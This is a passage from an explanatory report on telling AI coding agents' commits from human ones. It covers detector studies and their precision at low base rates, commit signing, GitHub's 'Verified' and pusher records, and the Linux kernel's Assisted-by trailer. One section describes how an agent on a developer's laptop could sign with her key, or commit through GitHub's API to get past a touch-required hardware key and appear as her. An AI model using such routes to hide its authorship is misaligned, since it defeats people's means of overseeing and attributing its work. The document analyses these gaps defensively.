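The searches above rely on a name, a trailer or another explicit sign of an agent. A commit without one might still be recognizable if agents write messages or code differently from people. Robbes and colleagues thought that detection methods more advanced than matching known names might be possible. In October 2026, Horikawa and colleagues reported testing this idea on 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 repositories. Their detectors did much better than chance, but most of the commits they flagged were labeled as human.

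### Building the test

The team started from the repositories in AIDev, the dataset of agents' pull requests. They kept projects that had at least 100 stars, dated from before 29 March 2020, and had at least 400 commits on the main branch in each of three 15-month periods. These are mature, active public projects, so the results may not apply to a company's private code or to a new project.

The first period ended the day before GitHub previewed Copilot in June 2021. The second ended on 23 December 2024, the day before Devin opened the earliest agent pull request in AIDev. The third, when coding agents were widely available, ran from June 2025 to August 2026.

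| Group | Commits | Median words in message | Median changed lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, 2020–21 | 2,504,139 | 7 | 16 |
| Human, 2023–24 | 2,509,950 | 8 | 16 |
| Human, 2025–26 | 2,654,096 | 9 | 21 |
| Claude Code | 141,034 | 65 | 60 |
| Copilot | 27,179 | 14 | 26 |
| Cursor | 1,160 | 36 | 41 |
| Google Jules | 313 | 56 | 36 |
| Devin | 75 | 60 | 47 |

Horikawa and colleagues identified Claude Code by its co-author trailer and the other four agents by their accounts. They removed ordinary bots, then counted every remaining commit as human unless it had a recognized sign of AI help. They left out Codex because their rules couldn't identify its commits.

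They then masked the markers by deleting lines that credited an agent, linked to its website or came from its maker's template, and by replacing any remaining tool names with a placeholder. Nora's export fix would lose its Claude trailer but keep the rest of its message and all of its code.

Each detector was trained on one set of repositories and tested on another. If commits from Nora's billing program had been in both sets, a detector could have scored well by learning her team's habits.

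The two detectors that matter most here are XGBoost and TF-IDF. XGBoost combines many small decision trees, and it used 32 measurements of each commit, such as message length and the number of changed lines per file. TF-IDF gives more weight to words that are frequent in one commit and rare in the others, and a simple statistical model then learns which words suggest an agent.

### Good rankings and many false alarms

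A detector scores each commit by how much it looks like an agent's. The detector's ROC AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen agent commit scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. An AUC of 1 means that every agent commit scores higher than every human one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Suppose two agent commits score 0.9 and 0.4, and three human commits score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The agent commit scores higher in five of the six possible agent-human pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. If the detector flags every score above 0.3, it flags both agent commits and one human commit, so its precision is 67%.

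If there were ten copies of each human commit, the AUC would still be 0.83, because the agent commit would still score higher in five out of six pairs. But the detector would flag two agent commits and ten human ones, so its precision would drop to 17%. When agent commits are rare, a detector can have a good AUC and still be wrong about most of the commits it flags.

This is roughly what happened in the main test, where agents wrote 5.9% of the commits. TF-IDF reached an AUC of 0.859 and XGBoost 0.792. The team used separate data to choose each detector's threshold for flagging a commit, looking for the best balance of precision and recall. At these thresholds, TF-IDF had a precision of 33.2%, the highest of any detector on the full test set, and a recall of 49.7%. XGBoost's precision was 18.4%.

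For 100,000 commits, the TF-IDF figures work out like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent commits | 2,930 | 2,970 | 5,900 |
| Human commits | 5,900 | 88,200 | 94,100 |
| Total | 8,830 | 91,170 | 100,000 |

The detector wrongly flags only about 6% of human commits, but there are so many human commits that these 5,900 false alarms outnumber the correct flags two to one. A program that called every commit human would miss every agent commit, which coincidentally also comes to 5,900 mistakes. That is fewer than the detector's total of 8,870.

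A missing flag is not very informative either, because agents wrote about 3.3% of unflagged commits, compared with 5.9% of all commits.

Precision would be higher in a project that used agents more. If the detector's error rates stayed the same, precision would be about 89% when agents made half of the commits and about 7% when they made 1%. An investigator therefore needs to know how common agent commits are to interpret a flag, but that is often what they are trying to find out.

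Looking only at the highest-scoring commits helps somewhat. Agents made 31.6% of the commits in XGBoost's top 1%, more than five times their share of all commits, but that top 1% contained only 5.3% of the agent commits. Horikawa and colleagues recommend using the scores to decide which commits to review first.

The team tested OpenAI's large language model gpt-6-sol on 4,000 commits, half of them by agents. It received the masked messages and code changes, along with 16 labelled examples. Its AUC was 0.802, compared with 0.783 for XGBoost on the same commits, and the difference could be due to chance. If agents made 5.9% of commits, the model's precision would be 14.3%.

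### Long messages give most of the signal

The detectors mostly picked up on how much an agent writes about a change. Horikawa and colleagues calculated the median message length in each repository, and the median of those values was 73 words for Claude Code and 10 for human commits from the same period. Their effect sizes imply that, in a typical repository, a randomly chosen Claude Code commit would have a longer message than a randomly chosen human commit about 85% of the time, but more added lines of code only about 61% of the time.

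Without the measurements of the commit message, XGBoost's AUC fell from 0.792 to 0.645. Removing any other group of measurements made almost no difference. A detector that used only the numbers of words in the message, changed lines and changed files reached an AUC of 0.789, nearly as good as with all 32 measurements. TF-IDF did as well with the message alone as with the message and the code, but with the code alone its AUC was 0.716.

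The team also checked whether anything besides size separated agent commits from human ones. They paired each agent commit with a human commit from the same repository, programming language and month, with a message and a change of similar size. For Claude Code, XGBoost's AUC fell from 0.786 to 0.543, little better than the 0.5 expected from guessing, and TF-IDF's fell from 0.860 to 0.600. When TF-IDF used only the code, its AUC on these pairs was 0.533.

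Pairing commits by size removes a real difference, since Claude Code normally writes long messages. But a developer can also remove it by telling the agent to keep its messages short.

The detectors help even less when a developer commits Claude Code's work by hand. The developer then writes the message, so only the code and the size of the change remain as evidence. If a developer writes the code and asks the agent to commit it, the agent's long message could cause a detector to wrongly flag the code as agent-written.

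Copilot's commits were easier to recognize among commits of similar size, with AUCs of 0.692 for XGBoost and 0.737 for TF-IDF. Masking an agent's name can leave other traces of its workflow. Most of Copilot's commits credit a human co-author, and many contain the line "Initial plan", which comes from the first commit on a Copilot branch. The team removed both kinds of line from the text that TF-IDF used. Putting them back raised its AUC for Copilot on the same commits from 0.737 to 0.907, so a study that overlooked these lines would largely be measuring how well a program finds markers.

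### New agents and later months

New agents appear often, so the team also tested the detectors on agents missing from the training data. For each agent, they removed every repository in which it appeared, trained on the rest, and tested on the removed repositories.

| Agent missing from training | XGBoost AUC | TF-IDF AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.702 | 0.524 |
| Copilot | 0.706 | 0.630 |
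| Cursor | 0.898 | 0.739 |
| Devin | 0.893 | 0.889 |
| Google Jules | 0.921 | 0.835 |

TF-IDF was the better detector in the main test, but it was almost useless on Claude Code commits when it hadn't been trained on any, apparently because it had learned the vocabulary of particular agents. The high figures for the last three agents are less certain because there were few commits to test, only 75 for Devin.

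The rule for flagging commits carried over even less well. The cut-off score the team had chosen using the other agents caught 0.5% of Claude Code's 141,034 commits, or about 700. Its precision was below 7% for every agent in this test.

Performance also changed from month to month. The team trained XGBoost on data from June 2025 and did not retrain it. Its AUC for Copilot fell from 0.83 in July 2025 to 0.61 in May 2026, then recovered to 0.78 in August. Horikawa and colleagues suggest that a change in how Copilot's work reached the main branch may have been the cause. The share of Copilot's messages with an "Initial plan" line fell from 26.3% in February to 8.8% in April and later recovered, and lists of squashed commits followed the same pattern. These lists make messages longer, so the detector may partly have been detecting squash merges. Anyone using it to track Copilot's popularity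 could therefore have reported a false decline.

For Claude Code, the same detector's precision rose from 2.8% to 32.0% over the following months because the agent's share of the tested commits grew from 0.3% to 10.8%. The detector's ranking of commits didn't improve, and it never found more than 9.1% of the agent's commits in any month.

Retraining improved detection of Claude Code commits. On commits from August 2026, the TF-IDF detector had an AUC of 0.631 when trained only on June 2025, and 0.801 when trained on every month up to July 2026. But retraining requires recent commits with reliable labels, and those labels come from markers, so detectors would also become harder to keep up to date if developers stopped leaving markers.

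### Human commits have become more like agents' commits

Human commits changed over the same years. Between the first period and the third, the median human message grew from 7 words to 9, and the median change from 16 lines to 21. The increase in message length is small next to the 65 words of a typical Claude Code message, but both increases were fairly consistent across the 1,224 repositories with human commits in all three periods.

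Agent commits are harder to distinguish from human commits made in the same period than from older ones. An XGBoost model trained against human commits from 2023–24 reached an AUC of 0.841, compared with 0.792 for one trained against human commits from the agents' own period. Using old commits as the human examples ensures that none were written with a coding agent, but it would make a detector look better than it is on current work.

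Coding agents can't explain all of the change, since human messages were already getting longer before December 2024. People may have started using chatbots or an editor's message generator, or projects may have adopted stricter message rules. The most consistent change in human messages was the spread of standard prefixes such as "fix:" and "feat:". People and agents use these prefixes about equally often, so this part of the change has little to do with resembling an agent.

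Changes to the code itself grew mainly between the second and third periods, and unmarked agent work is a plausible cause of that growth. Codex is a particular concern because the team's rules couldn't identify its commits, so any in these repositories probably ended up in the human group. Commits in that group may look more like agents' commits partly because agents made some of them.

### AgenTag's higher scores

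In *AgenTag*, Ghaleb (2026) reported much better results in August. He used 33,580 pull requests by five agents, this time including Codex, and 6,618 that AIDev attributes to people. His program examines the title and description, the commit messages, the added code, and 41 measurements such as the number of commits. It learns to represent pull requests as points, with those by the same agent close together, then gives a new pull request the label of the nearest group.

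To remove the markers, Ghaleb deleted not only trailers, links and templates but also the agents' names in ordinary sentences, even where "cursor" meant a database cursor.

In the first test, the program knew that an agent had made each pull request and had only to name the agent. Its average F1 was 0.96. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, which is low if either of them is low. That average gives large groups more weight, and Codex supplied 65% of the pull requests. With equal weight for each agent, the average was 0.84. A version that used only the descriptions and commit messages shows how much the agents differed:

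| Agent | Pull requests | F1 without markers | F1 with markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,793 | 0.983 | 0.992 |
| Copilot | 4,967 | 0.971 | 0.985 |
| Devin | 4,822 | 0.878 | 0.945 |
| Cursor | 1,540 | 0.739 | 0.832 |
| Claude Code | 458 | 0.446 | 0.717 |

Claude Code is the only one of the five agents that AIDev identifies by its trailer, so a detector that sees the trailer already has the label. The 0.446 is the fairer figure, and it shows that Claude Code is hard to tell from other agents without its marker. The small number of examples probably made this harder.

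In an earlier study, *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026), Ghaleb reached an F1 of 97.2% on the same task. The study listed multi-line commit messages as a distinctive feature of Codex. But a feature can help identify an agent because the agent rarely has it, and *AgenTag* found that Codex writes unusually short messages, with a median of 35 characters.

Identifying which agent wrote a commit is easier than telling whether an agent wrote it at all, because the first task doesn't require ruling out a human author. Codex's short messages distinguish it from Claude Code, but people also typically write short messages. A detector that mainly looks for long messages would probably miss many Codex commits.

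Ghaleb's second test used equal numbers of agent and human pull requests. The program reached an F1 of 0.89, or 0.85 from the title and description alone. In a stricter version, he used only the 810 repositories that contained both kinds and kept the training and test repositories separate. The text-only F1 was then 0.81.

A pull request gives a program more information than a commit does, since it has a description and often several commit messages. But most of the apparent conflict with Horikawa and colleagues comes from using equal numbers of agent and human pull requests. If an F1 of 0.89 means that the program labels 89% of each group correctly, then among 100,000 pull requests with the 5.9% agent share, it would find about 5,250 of the 5,900 by agents and wrongly flag about 10,350 of the 94,100 by people. Its precision would be 34%, almost the same as that of the best commit detector,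 though its recall would be much higher.

The two studies' results are also roughly the same when the tests are similar. Horikawa and colleagues reached an F1 of up to 0.780 on their balanced sample of commits, and they cite 0.769 from *AgenTag* for commit messages alone.

F1 can also be misleading when the groups differ in size. In the main test, TF-IDF had an F1 of 0.919, weighted by group size, even though two-thirds of the commits it flagged as agent-written were human-written. A program that labeled every commit human-written would have scored about 0.912.

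### The disputed open-tv pull request

Horikawa and colleagues describe a dispute in open-tv, an open-source media player. A contributor opened a pull request that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. None of its commits had an agent marker. The maintainer closed it as likely AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment. The contributor said they had used AI tools only for autocompletion.

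The missing marker fits both accounts. The size of the change may make an agent more likely, but people also submit very large changes, for instance after months of work on a private copy. The endorsements show that many users sympathized with the maintainer, but those users hadn't seen the contributor at work, so their endorsements aren't evidence of how the code was written.

A flag from the best detector wouldn't have settled whether an agent made the commit, because in a population like the one in the main test, only about one in three flagged commits would be an agent's. Session logs from the contributor's computer could show agent use, but if there were no logs, the contributor might have deleted them or never used an agent.

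The two sides also agree that AI contributed something. They disagree about how much, which the Git history can't settle.

Maintainers often have little evidence for judging whether an agent wrote a change. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) examined pull requests that maintainers had flagged as low-quality AI output. Most maintainers gave no reason, and the reasons others gave ranged from failed builds to "looks AI to me". Contributors had disclosed AI use in 14% of cases. Contributors in the other 86% were not necessarily hiding it, because some of the maintainers may have been mistaken.

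A maintainer who doesn't know who wrote an 8,770-line change can still decline it as too large to review, and anyone can check that objection.

### What the "human" label means

The open-tv commits would count as human under Horikawa and colleagues' rules, because in that study the label means only that nobody found a marker. Ghaleb's human examples have the same weakness, as they are pull requests that AIDev's searches didn't attribute to an agent. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also used the label this way, and it would have been wrong for most commits in the mathematics project that agents reportedly wrote.

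Ghaleb found that 334 (5.0%) of his 6,618 "human" pull requests contained an explicit sign of AI help that AIDev had missed. The share was 39.1% among the 87 that his program rated most likely to be an agent's, although the program wasn't given those signs. So some of its apparent false alarms were correct.

The same is probably true of the commit detectors. If 1,000 of the 5,900 false alarms in the earlier table were unmarked agent commits, precision would rise from 33% to about 45%. But if the detector had also missed 3,000 unmarked agent commits, recall would fall from 50% to about 40%. Horikawa and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know in which direction such errors would change their results.

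The agent examples have a weakness too. They all came from developers who had left the marker in place, and the researchers removed it afterwards. Someone hiding an agent's work may also rewrite its commit messages or split up its large commits, and neither study tested detectors on deliberately disguised work.

Horikawa and colleagues plan to check high-scoring human commits by hand, but this may not resolve many of them. Ghaleb read the 40 "human" pull requests with the highest scores and found that 14 disclosed AI help, 16 had a format typical of agents but no disclosure, and 10 were inconclusive.

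## Signed commits and GitHub's record of who pushed

A detector could have given the open-tv maintainer only a probability that an agent wrote the disputed code. A commit signature check either passes or fails, but a pass shows only that somebody or something used a particular private key. It doesn't show who wrote the code, and a terminal agent can often use the same key as the developer.

### How Git signs a commit

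Nora set up Git to sign all her commits, so Git also signed the export fix that Claude Code committed under her name. It took five steps:

1. Git put together the text of the commit: the tree and parent IDs, the author and committer lines, and the message with its trailer.
2. It wrote this text to a temporary file and started a signing program.
3. The program used Nora's private key to compute a signature for the text.
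4. Git inserted the signature into the commit as the `gpgsig` field.
5. Git computed the commit's ID from the complete object, including the signature.

The forum post *Git commit signing fails with `error: failed to fill whole buffer`* (robertodr, 2023) includes a trace of the second step. Git started the signing program of the password manager 1Password and passed it a key file, the word `git` to mark the signature's purpose, and a temporary file with the text to sign. The command would have looked the same if an agent had run `git commit`.

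Anyone with Nora's public key can check the result. They take the signature out of the commit, which restores the text from the first step, and test the two against the key. Code Storage, a Git hosting service, returns the signature together with the exact text it covers so that customers can run this check themselves. In outline:

```
signature = Sign(private key, commit without signature)
valid     = Verify(public key, commit without signature, signature)
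```

Neither signing a commit nor verifying its signature checks who or what made the commit. The signed text includes the author's name, so changing the name later breaks the signature, but verification still passes if the name was already false when the commit was signed.

The signature covers the trailer in the same way. If a colleague deleted the Claude trailer from the export fix, Nora's signature would no longer match. Nora could delete the trailer herself and still have a valid signature, because Git would sign the amended commit with her key.

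### GPG keys, SSH keys and short-lived certificates

Git can sign commits with several kinds of key. They differ mainly in why a reader should believe that a key belongs to Nora, and in how long that reason holds.

| Kind | What links the key to a person | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| GPG key | She publishes the public key or adds it to her GitHub account | Until it expires or she revokes it |
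| SSH key | She adds the public key to her GitHub account | It has no expiry date of its own |
| S/MIME certificate | Her employer issues a certificate for the key | Until the certificate expires or the issuer revokes it |
| Sigstore's gitsign | Sigstore issues a certificate after she logs in | About ten minutes |

GitHub's *About commit signature verification* describes SSH signatures as the simplest to generate, and a developer can reuse the key she already logs in with. According to GitLab's *Sign commits with your SSH key*, she can then sign every future commit by adding three lines to her Git settings. The GitLab page says this gives others "confidence that a Verified commit was authored by you". But the settings apply to every program that runs Git with them, including a terminal agent.

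Gitsign comes from Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software. It creates a new key, asks the developer to log in with an account such as Google or GitHub, and gets a certificate that links the key to her email address. A public log records when this happened, so a reader can later confirm that the certificate was valid at the time. The developer doesn't keep a long-lived key on her laptop that someone could steal.

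The login doesn't reliably stop an agent from signing, though. Gitsign's optional cache reuses a certificate until it expires, and an agent working beside Nora could sign during those minutes. Gitsign helps more with automated jobs, where the certificate can name the job instead of a person. GitHub checks certificates against a standard list of authorities that has not included Sigstore's, so readers have had to verify gitsign's signatures with other tools.

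### What GitHub's "Verified" label asserts

GitHub labels a commit "Verified" if its signature passes a check against a key that GitHub accepts. For GPG and SSH, that key must be a public key on a GitHub account. If the check fails, GitHub labels the commit "Unverified". Unsigned commits normally have no label.

GitHub's "Verified" label doesn't confirm that the author field is correct. Tom could make a commit that lists Nora as author and himself as committer, then sign it with his own key. Under GitHub's published rules, the commit would be labelled "Verified" unless Nora had turned on vigilant mode, which is off by default. With vigilant mode on, GitHub would show "Partially verified", because Tom's signature "doesn't guarantee the consent of the author".

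The same trick should work with Copilot's name in the author field. An unsigned forgery of a Copilot commit lacks the label, but a forger could get it by signing with a key from their own account. The engineer who traced line 88 should therefore have opened the label to see which key it referred to and also checked the committer.

GitHub signs commits with its own key when someone edits a file or merges a pull request on the website, and it publishes the public key so that anyone can check these signatures. Developers can also choose to have GitHub sign commits they make in Codespaces, its cloud development machines. GitHub's *About web commit signing* explains that on Enterprise Server, the edition that organizations run themselves, an administrator must first turn on signing for website commits.

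GitHub can also sign commits made by bots. Justin Hutchings of GitHub announced some years ago that the company had enabled this for all bots by default. According to the current documentation, GitHub signs a bot's commit only if the bot authenticates as itself and its request contains no custom author, committer or signature information. A program therefore can't get GitHub to sign as a bot and also choose a false author, so the signature is much better evidence than the bot's name alone.

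Since November 2024, GitHub has stored the result and time of the first successful check of a commit's signature instead of repeating the check later. GitHub's *Persistent commit signature verification now in public preview* (2024) explains that revoking the key afterward doesn't change the result. This is convenient when a developer leaves a company, but it also means that commits a thief signed with a stolen key can stay "Verified" after the owner revokes it.

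The stored time can help an investigator, because it doesn't come from the committer's clock. Suppose a thief had Nora's key from 3 to 10 September and signed a commit with a false date of 20 August. GitHub's `verified_at` value might then be 6 September. The gap would be a reason to ask Nora about the commit, but it wouldn't prove forgery, since she could have pushed August work late.

*GitHub Commit Autopsy* contrasts GitHub's label with a local check using `git verify-commit`. GitHub relies on its own record of who owns each key, while someone checking locally must decide which keys to trust, for example by keeping a file that matches colleagues' addresses to their public keys. The local check takes more work, but it is the only option for an investigator who has just a copy of the repository.

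### Which agents' commits have a signature

A terminal agent's commits have whatever signature the developer's Git settings produce. The practice for agents on other machines has changed several times:

| Agent | Signature | Whose key |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal agents | If the developer's settings ask for one | The developer's |
| Copilot cloud agent | On every commit since April 2026 | GitHub doesn't name it |
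| Claude Code's GitHub Action, default | None | None |
| The same, with `use_commit_signing` | Yes | GitHub's, for the Claude app |
| The same, with `ssh_signing_key` | Yes | The key's owner, who may be a person |
| Cursor's cloud agents | On new runs | Cursor doesn't name it |

Copilot's cloud agent originally couldn't sign commits, and until November 2025 GitHub automatically disabled it in any repository with a rule it couldn't follow, such as one requiring signed commits. *GitHub Copilot and Signed Commits* (2025), a blog post from June of that year, concluded that it was time to relax the signing requirement. In November, GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent as a bypass actor for rulesets* (2025) announced that administrators could instead exempt Copilot from the rule and keep it for people.

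The exemption became unnecessary on 3 April 2026. According to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026), the agent now signs every commit, so it can work in repositories that require signatures. GitHub says this gives readers confidence that the agent made the commit. The signing key is probably GitHub's own, since GitHub uses its own key to sign for other bots, and anyone can check this by verifying a commit's signature against GitHub's published key.

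An unsigned Copilot commit from February 2026 is normal, but one from June needs an explanation, such as a rebase or a forgery.

Claude Code's GitHub integration, `claude-code-action`, runs the agent in a job on GitHub when somebody mentions `@claude` in an issue or pull request. It normally authenticates as the Claude GitHub App, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions*. Its commits are unsigned by default, according to the integration's *Security* guide.

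That default dates from July 2025. According to release notes in devops-actions' *Claude Code Action Official* (2025), the earlier version created commits through GitHub's API, which signed them. The new version used normal Git commands instead, partly to work better with hooks.

A team can turn signing back on with `use_commit_signing: true`. The agent then creates commits through the API again, and GitHub marks them as verified from the app, but the agent can't rebase or cherry-pick (copy a commit from one branch to another). A workflow file hosted by Pigweed, a Google project for embedded software, uses this setting so that the bot's commits show as "Verified", according to a comment in the file.

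The alternative, `ssh_signing_key`, allows normal Git commands but can make the history harder to interpret. To set it up, the user creates a signing key without a passphrase, adds the public half to a GitHub account, stores the private half in the repository's secrets, and provides the account's name and ID. GitHub then shows the commits as verified and attributes them to the key's owner. If Nora uses her own account, an agent running on GitHub's servers will make commits that look like hers.

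Cursor's cloud agents also didn't sign their commits at first. In the forum thread *Cursor agent*, a user complained that this made it hard to contribute to open-source projects that required signed commits "due to legal reasons". Those reasons may have had more to do with contribution agreements than with cryptography, since a signature doesn't grant anyone the right to use the code. Lee Robinson of Cursor later announced that new cloud runs would sign commits without any change to the settings.

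Codex may still have trouble with rules that require signed commits. In *Codex Web creates empty branches in repositories with required signed commits*, a user reports that the cloud version could sign a commit on its own machine but never published it, so the branch on GitHub stayed identical to the one it started from. This is a single report, but it suggests another way to lose the record of an agent's work, because a developer who finds an empty branch may copy the changes and commit them personally.

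A signing requirement can therefore lead to more signed agent commits, or to agents' work being committed under people's names, but it doesn't keep agents out. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Signed Commits Enforcement* gives the usual reason for the rule, which is to verify that a trusted contributor created the commit and that nobody changed it afterwards. Its setup steps include configuring Git to sign commits automatically, after which a terminal agent on a contributor's laptop meets the requirement without further setup.

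### Four commits compared

The table below compares four commits to Nora's billing program. Claude Code's trailer is off, so the message contains no marker.

| What happened | Author field | Signature | Pusher | Who wrote the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora writes a fix, then commits and pushes it | Nora | Valid, Nora's key | Nora | Nora |
| Claude Code writes, commits and pushes a fix on her laptop | Nora | Valid, Nora's key | Nora | Claude Code |
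| Copilot's cloud agent writes, commits and pushes a fix | Copilot | Valid, the host's key | Copilot | Copilot |
| An intruder in Tom's account pushes a commit in Nora's name | Nora | None | Tom | The intruder, perhaps with an agent |

Nora's own fix and Claude Code's fix have the same author, signature and pusher. They differ only in the last column, which Git doesn't store. An SSH signature also has no field for the program that requested it.

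Suppose Claude Code wrote 60 of Nora's last 100 commits and her laptop signed all of them. An investigator who knew the total would give any one commit a 60% chance of being the agent's. Checking the signatures wouldn't change that estimate, because the agent's commits and Nora's all pass.

Other programs besides coding agents also sign commits with people's keys. Grafana Labs' *Git Sync* (2026), which saves monitoring dashboard changes to a Git repository, has been able to sign with the user's key since June 2026. Repositories that required signatures previously rejected its commits. GitHub and similar sites can now mark them as verified, even though nobody runs `git commit` by hand.

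Signatures are more useful for spotting the intruder. In an example from NetFoundry's *Why we verify GitHub commits*, a developer named Bob turns off signing, puts the name and email address of GitHub's automation bot on his latest commit, and pushes it. A rule requiring signatures would block his commit and the intruder's. Even without the rule, an unsigned commit under Nora's name should stand out if she always signs.

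### A separate key for each agent

An obvious improvement is to give the agent its own key. GitHub doesn't limit how many signing keys an account can have, so Nora could create one for Claude Code and select it through the environment variables in the agent's settings file:

```
{
  "env": {
    "GIT_CONFIG_COUNT": "1",
    "GIT_CONFIG_KEY_0": "user.signingkey",
    "GIT_CONFIG_VALUE_0": "/home/nora/.ssh/claude_signing.pub"
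  }
}
```

Commits that the agent runs would then have a different key from those Nora makes in another terminal window. This command lists each commit with the result of the signature check, the key's fingerprint and the author:

```
git log --format='%h %G? %GF %an'
```

If both keys belonged to Nora's GitHub account, GitHub would label both kinds of commit "Verified", and a reader would have to compare the keys to tell the commits apart. Putting the agent's key on a separate account with its own name and email address would make the difference visible on the page.

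This marker is harder to forge than a trailer, because a forger would need the agent's key, but it is no harder to remove. If Nora amends the commit in her own terminal, Git drops the agent's signature and signs the new version with her key. A signature from the agent's key is good evidence that the agent ran the commit, unless Nora used that key herself, which she would have little reason to do.

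A signature from Nora's key is still weak evidence that she wrote the code. The agent runs under her user account, so it may be able to use her key, and one Git command-line option overrides the setting above. She can also have the agent write a feature and then commit it herself. Separate keys therefore raise recall only when the agent commits with its assigned key.

Nora can prevent the agent from using her key by running the agent in a container or on another machine that doesn't have the key. Claude Code's cloud sessions are similar. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web*, signing keys and Git credentials stay outside the isolated machine where the agent works, at least on Anthropic's own servers. The agent therefore can't copy the keys, but Nora can still commit its code by hand.

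### A key that needs a touch

A hardware key keeps the private key inside a small device, which can require someone to touch it before each signature. An agent working on an unattended laptop couldn't sign with a key that requires a touch. For SSH keys of this kind, the signature contains a flag that records the touch.

The touch shows that somebody was at the device and allowed the signature, but not that they wrote or even read the code. If Claude Code runs `git commit` while Nora is at her desk, and she touches the device when it blinks, the signature looks like one on her own work. 1Password prompts the user when a commit needs a key it holds, and approving that prompt means the same thing as the touch.

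The requirement could also be hard to keep up. An agent that makes 40 commits in a day would need 40 touches, and rebasing a branch of 20 commits would need 20 more. Nora might start touching the device without looking, or choose a setting that accepts one touch for several signatures.

If Nora has logged in to GitHub's command-line tool, an agent on her laptop may also be able to bypass the device by creating a commit through GitHub's API. GitHub signs such a commit with its own key, under the identity of the logged-in account. The history would show a "Verified" commit by Nora even though she never touched the device to sign it. An investigator could use the key to tell this commit from her usual ones, but not from an edit she made on GitHub's website.

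The two methods work better together. If the agent has its own key, Nora's key requires a physical touch, and the agent has no login that lets it commit as her, then it can't sign as Nora without her noticing. This protects her against an agent or malware that impersonates her. It can't expose a developer who wants to pass off an agent's work as their own, because that developer will willingly touch the device.

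### Who pushed the commit

Git doesn't check the names in a commit, but the person or program that pushes it to GitHub has to log in. An older GitHub branch protection uses this login information to require approval from someone other than the last person to push. If Claude Code pushes with Nora's credentials, the push counts as hers, and someone else has to approve it.

GitHub's *Push attribution for commits in limited public preview* (12 October 2026) announced a lasting record of who pushed each commit. GitHub shows the pusher beside the author and committer on the website and through the API. The preview was open to GitHub Enterprise customers who requested access, so most open-source projects couldn't rely on it.

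The same announcement introduced a rule called `Committer must match pusher`. It blocks a push if the committer's email address isn't one of the pushing account's verified addresses. GitLab's *Push rules* includes a similar check on the committer's address.

The rule would stop Bob's forgery, because the automation bot's address isn't verified on his account. It would also stop the intruder in Tom's account from listing Nora as both author and committer. GitHub gives a similar example of an attacker who takes over a low-privilege account and makes commits that seem to come from a trusted maintainer.

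But the rule checks only the committer. The intruder could leave Tom as committer and use Git's `--author` option to name Nora as the author. The push would go through, and a reader who looked only at the author would still be misled. The new pusher record would show Tom's account, which is at least the right place to start an investigation.

The rule may also interfere with legitimate work. A maintainer who collects other people's commits on a laptop and pushes them together would be sending commits with other committers' addresses. A mismatch between committer and pusher is therefore a reason to look closer, but it doesn't prove forgery.

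None of this separates Nora's work from her terminal agent's. Claude Code pushes with the credentials stored on her laptop, so GitHub records Nora as the pusher, and her email address matches the committer field. Someone who stole those credentials would also pass these checks.

Running the agent in the cloud doesn't necessarily distinguish its pushes from the user's. According to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, Git on the agent's machine uses a limited credential, which a proxy (a server that passes the request on) exchanges for the user's real GitHub token. The proxy allows pushes only to the session's current branch, which limits the damage the agent could do. But GitHub receives Nora's token, so its record would presumably name her as the pusher even if her laptop was switched off.

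For GitHub's pusher record to identify an agent, a team has to give the agent its own account or app and let it push only with that. The record would then show the agent as the pusher even if the commit listed Nora as author. GitHub keeps this record outside the Git commit, so an investigator with only a clone wouldn't have it.

### Signatures after a rebase or a squash

A rebase on GitHub creates new commits without signatures. GitHub suggests rebasing locally instead and pushing the result. If Tom does that with automatic signing on, Git signs every new commit with his key, including those that replace Nora's and Copilot's. Their names stay in the author field, but the signatures show only that Tom's key was available when he rebased the branch.

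A squash on GitHub's website can be more misleading because GitHub signs the new commit. By default, Claude Code's GitHub Action pushes an unsigned commit and gives the user a link for opening the pull request. If Nora uses the link to open the pull request and Tom squashes it, the agent's changes normally end up in a commit with Nora as author, GitHub's signature and a "Verified" label, even though nobody forged anything.

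Rules that require signatures also affect merging. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* directs developers to squash commits locally, and according to the Enterprise Server version, pull requests can't be merged on the site at all when the rule applies. The signature on the main branch then usually belongs to whoever did the merge.

An investigator can still check the original signatures by fetching the pull request's commits from GitHub, here for pull request 412:

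```
git fetch origin refs/pull/412/head
git log --show-signature FETCH_HEAD
```

This would return the original author field, with the app's name, for Claude Code's unsigned commit, and a valid signature from Nora's key for a commit that a terminal agent made on her laptop with its trailer turned off.

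## The Linux kernel's rule for disclosing AI help

Signatures and push records look the same whether Nora or her terminal agent wrote a change, so a project that wants to know has to ask her. For part of 2026, the Linux kernel project asked contributors in its rules to name their AI tools in an Assisted-by trailer, but many didn't, and the project dropped the request that autumn.

### The rule as adopted

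Sasha Levin, a kernel developer at Nvidia, wrote the policy in *docs: add AI Coding Assistants documentation*, after senior developers had agreed on it at their 2025 Maintainers Summit. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and decides what goes into the main version, merged it on 10 February 2026, according to the *History log of /linux/Documentation/process/coding-assistants.rst*. CNX Software's *Linux 7.0 Release* (2026) lists the policy among the changes in that version, released in April.

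The original text of the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* gives this format:

```
Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION [TOOL1] [TOOL2]
```

The optional parts in brackets are for specialized analysis programs such as Coccinelle and sparse. Basic tools such as Git, compilers and editors don't belong in the line. The documentation's example is `Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse`.

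The policy also bars AI agents from adding Signed-off-by tags, because only a human can legally certify the Developer's Certificate of Origin. The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, check that it meets the kernel's licensing rules, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility for it.

Suppose Nora uses Claude Code to fix a network driver. Kernel contributors usually send their changes by email, and a maintainer turns each email into a commit. If Tom is the maintainer, the message might end like this (an invented example):

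```
Assisted-by: Claude:claude-opus-5.5 smatch
Signed-off-by: Nora Lind <nora@example.com>
Signed-off-by: Tom Reyes <tom@example.org>
```

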